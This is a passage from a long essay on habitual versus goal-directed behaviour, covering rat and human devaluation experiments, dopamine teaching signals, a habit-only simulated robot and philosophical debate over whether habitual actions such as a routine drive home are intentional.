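where *a* is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for the others. With a learning rate of 0.1, 22 presses raise the strength of pressing from 0 to 0.90. It makes no difference whether the pellets were delicious or disgusting. The 22 worthless pellets that almost wiped out the stored value would therefore *strengthen* a habit of this kind. To weaken it, the rat has to do something else when it is near the lever, and some other system has to get it to do so.

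In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulate how the two systems would interact in an agent choosing between action A, which paid off half the time, and action B, which never paid off. After 1,000 trials, they swapped the payoffs. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit continued to favour A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time. The habit system learns from every action, including those that the goal-directed system selects, so frequent deliberate choices gradually become habits.

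This would explain why people and animals often repeat their previous choices regardless of how those choices turned out. Miller and colleagues also cite evidence from the brain. Brain damage can impair habits or goal-directed action without impairing the other, so if habits were stored values, the brain should handle stored values and planning in separate places. Yet the signals for the two largely overlap, mostly in regions that support goal-directed action. Miller and colleagues therefore see stored values and planning as two ways of pursuing reward, and habits as something else.

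Evidence from human behaviour supports the same conclusion. De Wit and colleagues discuss studies that measured how much people relied on planning and on stored values in a two-step decision task. Reliance on planning predicted how well people adjusted when an outcome lost its value, but reliance on stored values did not. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of what it earned them. Responses made more often became stronger habits, and these habits had little relation to measures based on value.

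### A dopamine signal for repetition

A brain that learned by repetition would need a signal for how unexpected an action was, just as a brain that learns from reward needs a signal for how unexpected the reward was. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found such a signal in mice. They played the mice a burst of tones and rewarded them for poking their noses into a port on one side if the tones were mostly low and on the other side if they were mostly high.

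The researchers measured dopamine, a chemical that helps brain cells change their connections, in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when the mice received a reward and dipped when they did not. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when they moved towards the port on the side opposite to the recording. A bigger or smaller reward than usual did not significantly change dopamine there. The movement response shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger response, as expected if the signal reflects how poorly the situation predicted the action.

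These measurements alone would not show that the signal teaches the animal anything, so Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail while mice were making a choice. Over a session, the mice became biased towards that choice. They were no more likely to make it on the trials when the light came on, so the dopamine was not simply pushing them to one side. Releasing dopamine after the choice, when the mice learned the outcome, did not produce the bias. The mice did not prefer or avoid places where they received the stimulation, which suggests it was neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

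In a computer model, a system that learned only by repetition never mastered the task, because it started out choosing at random and kept repeating that. A system that learned from reward could master the task alone, but the two together learned faster. Consistent with the model, switching off cells in the tail of the striatum in mice had no significant effect early in training, but began to disrupt choices consistently once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right.

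The experiment supports the idea that repetition can train an animal without reward, but it did not test devaluation, so the claim that this signal produces habits that persist when the animal no longer wants the food rests on the models. The tail of the striatum also responds to threats such as loud noises and puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw those responses in the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals.

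### Whether the habitual rat still presses for food

A habitual rat takes no account of what food is worth, but *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* argues that it still presses the lever *in order to* get food. Reward strengthened the link between the lever and pressing, and animals have such links because they help to bring about rewarding outcomes. The press therefore has a purpose even though the rat does not want the food.

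This argument is harder to make if repetition strengthens habits without reward. A rat could then acquire a habit that had never done it any good. Greenstreet and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that animals usually repeat an action because it brought them something they wanted, so a habit indirectly preserves what was valuable over a long period. In primates, links of this kind can last more than 100 days without reward. That makes habits useful when the world is stable and rewards vary from day to day.

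Even so, having a useful origin is different from having a goal. When a habitual press fails to produce food, we can say it has gone wrong, but that standard comes from the habit's history, and the rat cannot use it to correct its behaviour. Only the goal-directed system can detect that the food is now worthless and make the animal do something else. Pressing would be the purpose of a rat with only the habit in roughly the way that pumping blood is the purpose of a heart. That is much less than representing a goal, as the minimal intentional agent does.

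### Attempts to overtrain people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues repeated Adams's experiment with people. They trained 31 participants to press buttons for M&Ms and Fritos while lying in a brain scanner. Abstract pictures on a screen showed which snack was available. Sixteen people trained on one day and 15 trained on three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it and went back to the buttons, which now gave no food. The people with one day of training pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

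De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce a habit through extra practice. The last two attempts closely followed Tricomi's procedure, except that the participants were not in a scanner. The Bayes factor in the table is how many times better the results fit a model in which the amount of training does not change the effect of devaluation than a model in which it does. A Bayes factor below 1 favours the second model.

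| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnecting one electrode | 1.77 |
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removing one earpiece | 0.71 |
| Pressing a key for coins on a screen | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" that made some coins cost points | 4.04 |
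| Pressing a button for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | 1,897 or 8,642 presses on average | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal | 3.96 |
| Pressing a button for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 2,105 or 11,407 presses on average | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal | 3.71 |

The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but even there the people with the most practice were no less flexible than those with only four trials per signal. People in the shock experiment reduced their responses by 74% on the side where the electrode no longer worked and by only 2% on the other side. The popcorn experiment included a speeded test in which people had to respond only for the snack they preferred. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the preferred one and fewer than three times for the other.

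Pool, Gera and colleagues ran a larger study, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control* (2022). Four laboratories, with Tricomi among the collaborators, tested 306 people on her snack task and announced their main analysis in advance. Extra training had no statistically significant effect in any of the five samples. On average, people with or without the extra training still pressed less for the snack they no longer wanted.

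According to a statistical model of the results, that average combined 94 people who had adjusted their pressing with 212 who had adjusted it little or not at all. About 68% of those with moderate training were in the second group, compared with 71% of those with extensive training. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task may turn most people's behaviour into a habit on the first day, leaving little for further practice to change. De Wit and colleagues concluded from their own results that tasks of this kind mostly measure goal-directed control, which is nearly the opposite view.

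Another possibility is that people still wanted the food a little. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, and a person who is tired of M&Ms may still not mind winning a few more. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an experiment fails to make an outcome sufficiently unwanted, researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts people to work for it. Letting people eat their fill left the response to the cue intact, but completely removing the reward's value disrupted it. If Pool's experiment also reduced the food's value only slightly, many of its 212 participants may have been acting toward a goal rather than out of habit.

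Stress might explain some of the disagreement between studies. Among the 199 people in Pool's study who completed questionnaires, those with low levels of worry and related feelings became less flexible with more training, while those with high levels seemed inflexible from the start. Pool and colleagues note that people who volunteer for brain scans tend to be less anxious than other volunteers, which could be why Tricomi found an effect of training. De Wit and colleagues had suggested instead that the noise and stress of the scanner sped up habit formation. Neither explanation has much support yet. Pool's analysis was exploratory and cannot show that stress caused the difference.

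### Catching a habit before the person corrects it

People may form habits in these experiments and then override them before they press anything. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this by controlling how long people had to respond. Participants spent four days learning which key to press for each symbol, and then the researchers changed some of the correct answers. People learned the new answers easily and could give them when they had time. When they had to respond within roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key. More practice made the old response ready sooner, which made people more likely to press the old key by mistake.

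This is good evidence that practice creates something automatic in people. Hardwick and colleagues changed which response was correct rather than making a reward unwanted, so their result is not quite the same as what Adams showed in rats. It still suggests why the snack experiments so often fail. People had 20 seconds to press as much or as little as they liked, which was plenty of time to notice that they no longer wanted the snack.

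More recent work has also found habits by looking at quick responses. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a series of maze tasks in which extra training led people to make more habitual mistakes. The effect remained when the researchers removed every stage of the task except the maze. When they also tested people in just one context, so that nobody had to keep switching between plans, there was only a statistical trend. This fits the idea that people fall back on habits when something else occupies their attention.

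Changing the test has not always helped. Molinero and colleagues broke the link between action and reward in people, but this also failed to detect habits produced by training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports more success and suggests why other studies had so little. Habits depend heavily on context, and a laboratory is unlike the places where people usually form them. Experiments also tend to pack practice into a few long sessions, while habits develop better when practice is spread out. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254, far longer than the three days of pressing for Fritos.

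### How much of daily life is habit

Shenhav helped develop the theory of value-free habits, but he doubts that such habits account for much of daily life. The human experiments give his view some support. Repeating an action does not show that a person has stopped caring about its result. Someone who makes coffee every morning will usually stop if the coffee tastes of soap. Her routine can take little thought and still depend on her wanting the coffee.

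Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) take a different view of such routines. They reanalysed data on *action slips*, in which people do the usual thing when they meant to do something else, and concluded that habits become active whatever the person's goals are. On this view, the woman's coffee-making may be both habitual and useful to her, and the habit becomes visible only when it conflicts with her goal. Wood and colleagues also quote the psychologist Jan De Houwer's warning that one can always invent some goal to explain a habitual action, which would make it impossible to refute the claim that all behaviour is goal-directed.

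How automatic an action feels is not a reliable guide to whether it is a habit either. In the popcorn experiment by de Wit and colleagues, people with three days of training were more likely than the others to say they had pressed without having to remember to, but they were just as good at giving up on the snack they did not want. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found that practice made responses feel more automatic without making behaviour more habitual overall, although people who reported more automaticity did make more slips.

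The closest everyday parallel to Adams's rats is a field experiment, described by de Wit and colleagues, in which researchers gave people stale popcorn. In a cinema, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate more of it than others did, but in a meeting room the strength of their cinema habit made no such difference. The popcorn was equally stale in both places, so the familiar surroundings seem to have kept them eating.

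## A simulated robot that has only habits

Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran built a simulated robot that acts only from habit. It repeats what it did before in similar situations, and it has no rewards, needs or predictions. Unlike Adams's rats, it cannot switch to goal-directed action when its habits fail. It is nearly the opposite of a pure maximiser, which uses the past only as evidence about the future.

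Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, wanted to revive an older and broader idea of habit. Besides his theory about reward, Thorndike had proposed a *law of exercise*, that repetition alone strengthens the link between a situation and a response. Psychologists paid it little attention. Ludvig, who later worked on habits without values in animals, recalls in The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) that he first heard of it after his doctorate. Egbert and Barandiaran compare habits to paths across a field. Walkers wear down the grass, which makes others more likely to take the same route, and the grass grows back where people stop walking.

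### A record of past movements

At any moment, the robot's sensor readings and motor settings make up its state, which is a point in *sensorimotor space*. This space has one dimension for each sensor and each motor. In one simple version, the robot moves along a line and has one light sensor and one motor, so the space is two-dimensional. If the robot rocks back and forth, it gets the same light reading at a given position whichever way it is moving, but its motor setting is different. The two directions therefore correspond to different points in the space, and the robot can respond to them differently.

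As the robot moves, it stores records called *nodes*. Each node contains the robot's state at the time (its position, *p*), how fast each reading and setting was changing (its velocity, *v*), and a weight, *w*, which starts at 0. The node does not record whether the movement led to anything good.

A node matters more when the robot's present state is close to it. If *r* is the distance between them, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 in each dimension, the closeness is

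*c* = 2 / (1 + exp(1000*r*²)).

This is 1 at the node itself, about 0.15 at a distance of 0.05, and less than 0.0001 at a distance of 0.1, so only very similar past states have much effect. The weight matters through a second factor,

*ω* = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025*w*)),

which is 1 for a new node, approaches 0 as the weight falls and can never exceed 2.

The weight changes at the rate −1 + 10*c*. It falls by 1 per unit of time when the robot is far away and rises by 9 when the robot is exactly at the node, so one unit of time there makes up for nine spent far away. The robot adds a new node only where the existing ones give poor coverage, meaning the sum of *ωc* over them is below 1. If the nodes along a path fade while the robot is still using it, the robot adds new ones.

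### From the record to the next movement

A node begins to influence the motors 10 time units after the robot creates it. Without this delay, the newest nodes, which are always close by, would overwhelm the older ones. The motor settings then change at the rate

Σ *ωc*(*v* + *a*) / Σ *ωc*,

where the sums run over the active nodes. The formula uses only the motor parts of *v* and *a*, because the robot controls its sensor readings only indirectly, by moving. The velocity *v* makes it repeat the earlier change. The term *a* pulls it towards familiar states:

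*a* = (*p* − *x*) − ((*p* − *x*) · *u*)*u*,

where *x* is the present state and *u* is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of *v*. The subtraction leaves only the sideways part of the pull, so that a node does not drag the robot back along the path it has just travelled. The 2014 paper misprinted this formula, but the simulations used the correct one, according to Egbert and Barandiaran (2015), in *Corrigendum*.

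Suppose one node lies 0.02 from the present state and another lies 0.05 away on the opposite side, both with a weight of 0. The nearer node has about 84% of the influence. If it records the motor speeding up by 0.1 per time unit and the other records it slowing by 0.1, the motor will speed up by about 0.07 per time unit, ignoring *a*. If the robot has stayed away from the nearer node for 1,000 time units while the other node has kept its weight, the nearer node's share drops to about 45% and the motor slows slightly instead.

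### What the robot did

Egbert and Barandiaran first made the robot on the line rock back and forth on one side of the light for 20 time units. When they handed control to the nodes, it kept rocking at about the same speed and distance from the light. They later moved it back to its starting point, and it soon returned to the same pattern.

They then gave a two-wheeled robot two light sensors and put it in a square arena with a light in the middle. For 100 time units, a simple program drove it straight towards the light, towards the light in a weaving path, or away from the light. The nodes then controlled the robot, and every 50 time units the experimenters moved it to a random place and gave it random motor settings. It still tended to approach or avoid the light in the way it had learned.

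Another robot had no training and started with 5,000 nodes generated by random walks through sensorimotor space. Egbert and Barandiaran released it repeatedly from random positions and sorted its eventual paths by eye into five groups. In one group, the robot traced a square with rounded corners around the light. Robots with other random nodes developed habits that kept them away from the light. Some habits caused their own end. For example, one robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until the brighter readings caused different nodes to influence its movement.

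Gillard, Fix and Dutech (2022) reproduced the work in *[Re] Modeling habits as self-sustained patterns of sensorimotor behavior* and published their code. Gillard's doctoral thesis, *Auto-organisation multi-échelle pour l’émergence de comportements sensorimoteurs coordonnés* (2022), describes several of the repeated experiments. The light-seeking robot stopped between 1.3 and 1.4 units from the lamp in all 16 runs after training, as it had during training. The light-avoiding robot mostly stayed further away. The weaving robot sometimes approached the lamp as trained, but in other runs it circled near the edge of the arena, which it had not been trained to do. Gillard warns that this habit arose from the particular random positions in that experiment and might not appear again. The reproduction supports the claims that the model can preserve a trained pattern and produce new ones.

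### A standard without a goal

Egbert and Barandiaran belong to the *enactive* tradition, which explains minds through an organism's continuing interaction with its surroundings rather than through internal representations. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde give three conditions for minimal agency. A system must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its own behaviour in them, and regulate that behaviour according to norms.

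The norms come from what the system needs to continue existing, so even a bacterium has them. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, contrast the bacterium with a planet, which cannot fail to follow its orbit. A coffee machine can fail, but only by the standards of the people who designed it or want coffee.

A habit also needs certain conditions to continue. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), which presents a later version of the robot, identifies a habit's norms with those conditions. When the robot travels round its rounded square, it renews the nodes that keep it on that path, which helps preserve the habit. Enough movements away from the path will end it. The designers wrote the rule for renewing nodes, but they did not choose the square. The robot's past has therefore set a standard that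 its present movement can meet or miss, although no node represents the square as a goal. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* likewise describes habits as a source of norms separate from the body's metabolic needs.

Under the 2014 equations, a habit doesn't strictly depend on being performed. The motor formula takes an average, so only the nodes' relative influence matters. If all the nodes faded in the same proportion, the robot would at first move exactly as before. An unused habit loses control only when other nearby nodes become stronger by comparison. In the 2022 version, a node has no influence once its weight reaches zero, and the robot moves at random in unfamiliar states, so a habit disappears if the robot goes long enough without performing it.

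### From one habit to a web

The 2014 paper leaves open whether one habit is enough for agency. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama say they think it is not. They grant that a single habit has a basic kind of norm, but say that it "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". Nail-biting, for example, keeps itself going using a person's hands and teeth, whether or not it benefits them.

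They think that proper norms arise when many habits depend on one another. They compare this to a body, in which the liver and lungs need the heart to pump at a suitable rate and the heart needs them. Someone's habit of getting up early may support her habit of running before work, which helps her sleep well enough to get up early again. If she starts reading the news in bed until two in the morning, that habit may sustain itself very well and still be bad for the others. *Attention is all they need* (2024) applies the same idea to habits that technology companies encourage, judging them by their effect on the network of habits that makes up a person.

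Barandiaran and Rama also explain goals in these terms, as *second-order constraints*, or temporary patterns that organise other patterns of behaviour. Wanting coffee, for example, organises walking to the kitchen, opening a cupboard and pouring water. Each of these actions has smaller goals, and the coffee may serve a larger one, such as staying awake. The goal can be a state that the whole system tends towards until the coffee is ready, and need not be a picture of the finished coffee.

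Behaviour directed at such a goal must start as an action aimed at it, and must adjust to disturbances or switch to another method along the way. It must also end appropriately, which can mean that the agent registers success and moves on, or gives up for a reason connected with the goal. Persisting can also be appropriate if the goal is still out of reach.

The light-seeking robot seems to do much of this, since it corrects its course after the experimenters move it and stops near the lamp. But it stops because its training linked those light readings with slow wheels. If an obstacle held it in place, it could not look for another route *in order to* reach the light.

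Barandiaran and Rama contrast chains of mechanical causes with a mistake that babies make. A baby who has repeatedly found a toy under one cloth often reaches there again, even after watching someone hide it under another. They argue that the baby has a goal, and that her error is a failure to coordinate her reaching with that goal. A robot with only the reaching habit could make the same movement, but it would not be searching for a toy, so the movement would not conflict with a goal.

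The later robot does have several habits. The experimenters ran ten simulations with light sensors and ten with sound sensors, then analysed one of each that had developed a wide variety of habits. The robot with light sensors turned in squarish loops for about 450 time units, stopped, and briefly returned to them three times near the end. It followed the moving light in some of its habits and avoided it in others. In some of the other simulations, the robot quickly settled into one pattern and stayed in it.

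The robot's habits can affect one another. For instance, a habit that keeps it in the dark prevents it from developing any habit that needs bright light. But nothing in the equations would make the robot drop a habit because it threatened the others. Its collection of habits therefore falls short of the kind of web that Barandiaran and Rama require.

### Whether the robot can make a mistake

The fact that a habit keeps itself going does not obviously make it correct. Barandiaran and Rama compare a simple habit to a river, which carves its bed and then flows where the bed leads it. But a river that bursts its banks has made no mistake, so self-reinforcement alone is not enough for a norm. They can reply that the river lacks a web of interdependent activities, but then a single habit also needs that web before departures from it count as errors.

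The robot records its departures from a habit and may repeat them, even though its pull towards familiar states can look like the correction of a mistake. Gillard saw this after training a robot on two patterns. A newly active node knocked the robot's motor settings off their usual path, and in three of the four runs he describes, the disturbance became part of the lasting pattern. Nothing in the model therefore distinguishes a mistake from the start of a new habit. A pianist who keeps playing the same wrong note may also be forming a habit, but the note is still wrong by the standard of the piece, and she can use that standard to correct herself.

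One could also require that an agent following a norm respond to whether things are getting better or worse. The robot fails this requirement because its nodes influence its movements less as they lose weight, so a habit becomes less likely to occur just when it most needs renewing. Thirst, by contrast, usually gets stronger as an animal runs short of water.

Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell comes closer. The cell needs a resource to maintain its chemistry, and it moves towards higher concentrations of that resource. In some conditions it can survive indefinitely. In others, which they call *precarious*, it is still alive but will die unless something changes, so it can be failing and still recover. They call the change in conditions that would return the cell to safety the *normative field*, and they count its behaviour as following the norm when the effects of that behaviour correlate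 positively with the field.

But correlation is weaker than sensitivity. A cell that always swam towards sugar could satisfy the definition wherever it happened to need more sugar. Its movements would be good for it, but they wouldn't depend on how well it was doing. The habit robot's movements need not even be good for the robot, only for the habit. An observer can tell when the robot has left its usual path, but the robot cannot use that as a reason to return.

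Egbert and Barandiaran suggest adding internal quantities such as blood sugar to the robot, to study how healthy and unhealthy habits form. This could give the robot something like the bodily needs in Keramati and Gutkin's model, but the robot would then no longer have only habits.

### When the world changes

A robot with only habits can recover after someone moves it, and it can use its sensors to switch between habits. Gillard trained one robot to move in one looping pattern when a sensor read 0 and in another when it read 1. Setting the sensor to 0.5 produced a mixture of the two, and lowering it to 0.49 was enough to favour one pattern.

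The robot has more trouble when the same situation calls for a new response. In another experiment, Gillard trained a robot on two patterns in succession, with no sensor reading to tell them apart. Once it was free to move, it returned to the first pattern in all four runs, although the nodes from the second were newer and had higher weights. The two paths crossed in sensorimotor space, and the robot had added no new nodes at the crossings because the old ones already covered them. The robot cannot delete a node or change the movement that the node records. A node can only fade, and each return to that state strengthens it again.

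The robot also cannot learn a change that its state does not reflect. Egbert and Barandiaran give the example of training it to make movements of one size for ten seconds and another size for the next ten. Without a sensor for the passage of time, it could not reproduce the switch, because the same state would sometimes require one movement and sometimes the other.

Suppose the light began to damage the robot without affecting its sensors or motors. An agent that wanted to stay intact, and learned about the damage, would keep away. The light-seeking robot would continue to approach, because its nodes contain no information about harm. Switching the light off would disrupt the habit, because the robot would no longer get the readings that had guided it. The robot can therefore lose a habit it can no longer carry out, but it cannot give one up because it is harmful or pointless. In the 2022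 version, random movement might then lead the robot into a new habit, which would last only if the robot could keep repeating it, regardless of whether it did the robot any good.

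## A driver who takes the usual road out of habit

People, unlike the simulated robot, can notice that a habit has taken them to the wrong place and turn back. Suppose a woman drives home from work by the same road every weekday. On Monday she has no errands and goes straight home. On Tuesday she means to buy milk at a shop along the way, but she is thinking about work, drives past the shop and remembers the milk only when she reaches her house. She made much the same movements on both days. Philosophers disagree about whether such drives are intentional and whether the driver has a reason for them.

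### Whether she is acting

Tuesday's drive looks like an action slip. Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, separates slips from similar failures. If the driver had felt tired and decided that the milk could wait, she would have changed her mind, which isn't a slip. A pedestrian who is lost in thought and misses the green light hasn't slipped either, because she doesn't carry out her intention at all. A slip carries out an intention wrongly. Tuesday's drive is close to the pedestrian's case, since the driver let the shop go by. It counts as a slip if she had planned to drive home by way of the shop and carried out that plan with a step missing.

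Pollard contrasts habits with reflexes and with processes such as digestion, which people can do little about. The driver could have pulled over at any point on either day, so by his standard she was in control of both drives, even though they were automatic. He adds that we hold people responsible for what they do from habit. For example, a British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry at Calais is still to blame.

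Amaya argues in *Out of Habit* that slips differ from cases where a habit interferes with someone's agency, much as reading interferes in the *Stroop task*, where people have to name the colour of a word's ink. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, it is harder to say "blue", even for people who know exactly what is happening. On Tuesday the driver was not struggling against her habit to reach the shop, and remembering the milk would have been enough to make her stop.

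Probably neither drive was entirely habitual. *There Are No Habitual Actions* recommends calling the processes behind an action habitual, rather than the action itself, because even a simple action usually involves several processes, only some of which are habits. The driver may follow the road out of habit while paying close attention to a cyclist.

### What would make the drive intentional

The driver didn't think about the route on either day, but defenders of the standard theory can reply that her beliefs and desires influenced her without her noticing. *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (Kalis and Ometto, 2019) discusses versions of this reply by Peter Railton and Nomy Arpaly. On this view, the driver's wish to get home and her belief about the road would both make sense of Monday's drive and cause it.

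Kalis and Ometto ask what justifies assuming that these unconscious states exist in exactly the cases where the theory needs them. They also see a conflict with how the theory handles Davidson's climber, whose desire unnerves him into loosening his grip. Causal theorists usually exclude his case by requiring that an agent have her means in mind or endorse her reason as a reason, and habitual action seems to lack both.

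The second objection is less damaging than it looks. Amaya uses John Bishop's test of whether an intention's content shapes the movement or the intention merely sets it off. The climber's intention only makes him nervous. The driver's intention to go home takes her to her own house, and if she had intended to go to the airport, she would normally have taken another road. Her behaviour can depend on her intention in this way whether or not she is aware of it.

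On the first objection, Mylopoulos gives a detailed account of how an intention could guide a routine unnoticed. The intention activates a *motor schema*, a stored representation of the general form of an action, such as the steps in tying a shoelace. A well-practised schema can run through its steps without a new intention for each one, but attention has to keep it active over competing schemas. On Tuesday, the driver's attention lapsed and the schema for the plain drive home took over.

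Mylopoulos supports this with a 1999 experiment by Manly and colleagues, in which people had to press a key for every digit except 3. Those who did badly tended to report more everyday slips. The link weakened when the researchers changed the task to require less sustained attention, even though people still had to hold back at each 3. This is good evidence that lapses of attention contribute to slips, but only indirect evidence that an unnoticed intention guides the drive when nothing goes wrong.

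Kalis and Ometto instead follow Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The agent must know what she is doing without observing herself, and normally also what she is doing it for. Someone who unknowingly leans on a doorbell can't say why she is ringing it. The agent must have this knowledge throughout the action, but it need not come from earlier deliberation or be at the front of her mind.

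If a passenger had asked the driver on Monday why she was on that road, she would have said that she was going home. On Tuesday she might have given the same answer and then remembered the milk. Kalis and Ometto discuss a similar case, in which a runner with an injured knee reaches for her running shoes at the usual hour. She knows that she is reaching for them to run, but is surprised when she remembers the injury. By the same reasoning, the driver went home intentionally and for a reason on both days, but she did not intentionally skip the shop. Other habitual actions may not be intentional. Kalis and Ometto mention Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched off in perfect formation, perhaps without knowing that they were doing so.

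In *The Argument from Slips*, Amaya objects to Anscombe's followers with the case of a man who has just moved house and drives to his old one. He leaves the car park and joins the motorway in order to get home, so his action has a means-end structure. But if someone asked him how to get home, he would describe a different route. If they asked why he was driving south when he now lives in the north, he would have no answer. The objection is weaker in the case of the woman who forgot the milk, because her road does lead home. She would have no answer only if someone asked how driving past the shop was helping her to buy milk.

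Asking her a question may also make her start paying attention, so she could be working out her answer on the spot. Kalis and Ometto consider a related worry about experiments in which people seem to invent their reasons. In one, people chose between identical pairs of tights and said they had picked the best pair, although its position had influenced their choice. Kalis and Ometto reply that these people were wrong about the tights and about what had influenced them, but knew that they were trying to pick the best pair. That seems right for people carrying out a task they have just been given, but it is less obvious for a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

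### Whether she has a reason

Pollard thinks that people often act rationally from habit without acting for reasons. In his view, Davidson's followers miss this because they model all rational action on deliberation. Taking the usual road could then be sensible even if none of the driver's reasons caused it. In *Familiar Paths*, Hornett (2021) rejects the view that habits are mindless dispositions and argues that habits affect the reasons for which people act.

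Amaya thinks the driver acts for a reason even on Tuesday, though it is a bad one. In one sense, a person acts for a reason only if she judges, or would judge, that her present aims and beliefs justify what she does. Tuesday's drive fails this test, because the driver would have stopped if she had thought about it. In another sense, a person acts for a reason if her action comes from a disposition that generally tracks reasons and that she acquired partly because it does. Driving that road became a habit because it had taken her home hundreds of times.

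He compares such a habit to a default in reasoning. When she intends to go home, she takes this road unless she thinks of a reason against it, and on Tuesday she did not think of the milk in time. The habit leads her from the intention to the action without giving her a belief that the action is the best means.

The driver does not seem to have believed, even for a few minutes, that she had no errand. Beliefs combine with one another and influence many kinds of behaviour, so if she had believed this, she might also have told her husband on the phone that they had plenty of milk. Amaya points out that a slip usually affects one routine and puts a well-practised action in place of the right one. People also recognise a slip as soon as someone mentions it, whereas they often defend a false belief.

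Warnings also do little to prevent slips. Amaya's main example is Johannes Mehserle, a police officer who shot and killed Oscar Grant in Oakland in 2009 and said he had meant to use his taser. Prosecutors argued that the killing was intentional. Amaya accepts that it was a slip but does not think this excuses it. The officers' trainers had warned them about confusing the two weapons. But Mehserle had spent many hours practising with his gun and at most ten with the taser, and he had never practised with the taser while carrying both.

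Amaya's account fits some slips better than others. Mylopoulos describes someone who goes to the sink to wash a dish and washes their hands instead. Washing one's hands has never cleaned a dish, so past success in carrying out the intention to wash a dish cannot explain the mistake. More likely, the sink and the tap activated a competing routine.

Slips may also be a poor guide to normal action. Anton Ford compares the theory of action to anatomy, which mainly studies healthy bodies. Amaya answers that a process can work normally and still give a bad result. Relying on habit saves attention but occasionally leads to a wrong turn. If habit rather than belief guided the driver past the shop on Tuesday, it may well have guided her along the same stretch on Monday, when her habit and her beliefs agreed. Her beliefs could still have led her to change course on Monday if, say, she had found the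 road closed.

### When nothing recommends the habit

For Amaya, a habit supplies the means to an end that the agent already has. Owens (2017), in *Habitual Agency*, argues that a habit can move someone who sees nothing good in the action. In one of his examples, Chris arrives at a beach and finds most people sunbathing naked. He thinks "I don't go naked in public" and chooses to keep his trunks on, without comparing the merits of the two options or even judging that keeping them on is permissible.

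Owens considers only habits acquired through repeated choice, which excludes things like absently probing a gap in one's teeth. Acting from such a habit may involve a choice, but it can't result from weighing the merits on that occasion. Suppose the driver reaches a junction where a new bypass has opened, thinks "I always go this way" and takes the old road. On Owens's view her choice is free and intentional, although no judgement about which road is best governs it.

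Even if the habit saves her the trouble of deliberating, Owens denies that a hidden benefit is enough to make her choice intelligible. He imagines a man who craves sawdust and eats it, seeing no point in doing so. If the sawdust happened to cure a vitamin deficiency, his behaviour would be good for him but no more intelligible.

Owens also denies that a habit is a *policy*, a general intention that someone adopts for a reason. A man who runs every morning to live longer, and then learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure, can't sensibly carry on just because it is his policy. A habit may have no such reason behind it. Someone might walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row, and by Friday have a habit of walking. Losing any one of those reasons would not undermine the habit.

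Even so, Owens's boldest claim does not apply to the usual road. His other main example is Sarah, who tells an author that she had reservations about a chapter of his book, although she sees nothing good in saying so. He argues that her honesty makes sense because she regards truthfulness as valuable for its own sake. He doubts that a habit valuable only for its effects could make sense of an action when the agent knows those effects will not follow. The usual road is valuable because it leads home. If the driver knew that a landslide had blocked it and still turned onto it, "I always go this way" would explain the mistake but not make it sensible.

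Even in Sarah's case, a critic can say that she prefers not to lie. Owens replies that she can value truthfulness as a trait while seeing nothing desirable about telling the truth on this occasion. But the thought "I'm no liar" could easily express a preference about how she acts, and his example does not rule this out.

### Stored choice or separate source

What a full intentional agent needs depends on who is right in these disagreements. If the causal theorist is right, the driver's habit is the stored product of earlier choices. She once had reasons for taking this road, and the habit saves her from reconsidering them. With unlimited time and attention, she could give up all her habits and still do everything she now does intentionally.

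If Amaya is right, people's preferences may still set their aims, but a habit can lead them from an aim to an action without a belief about the best means. If Owens is right, some habits can make people act without any aim that the action serves. A pure maximiser could then tell the truth as often as Sarah does, but not in the same way, because it would lie whenever lying had better expected consequences.

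Tuesday's slip doesn't settle the matter, because a stored choice can also be out of date. Overtrained rats and hurried people in the laboratory repeat old responses too. Changing the driver's destination would be more informative. If she often set out for the airport and ended up at home, her surroundings would be controlling her regardless of what she intended. That would count against both the causal theorist and Amaya's claim that such habits carry out intentions.

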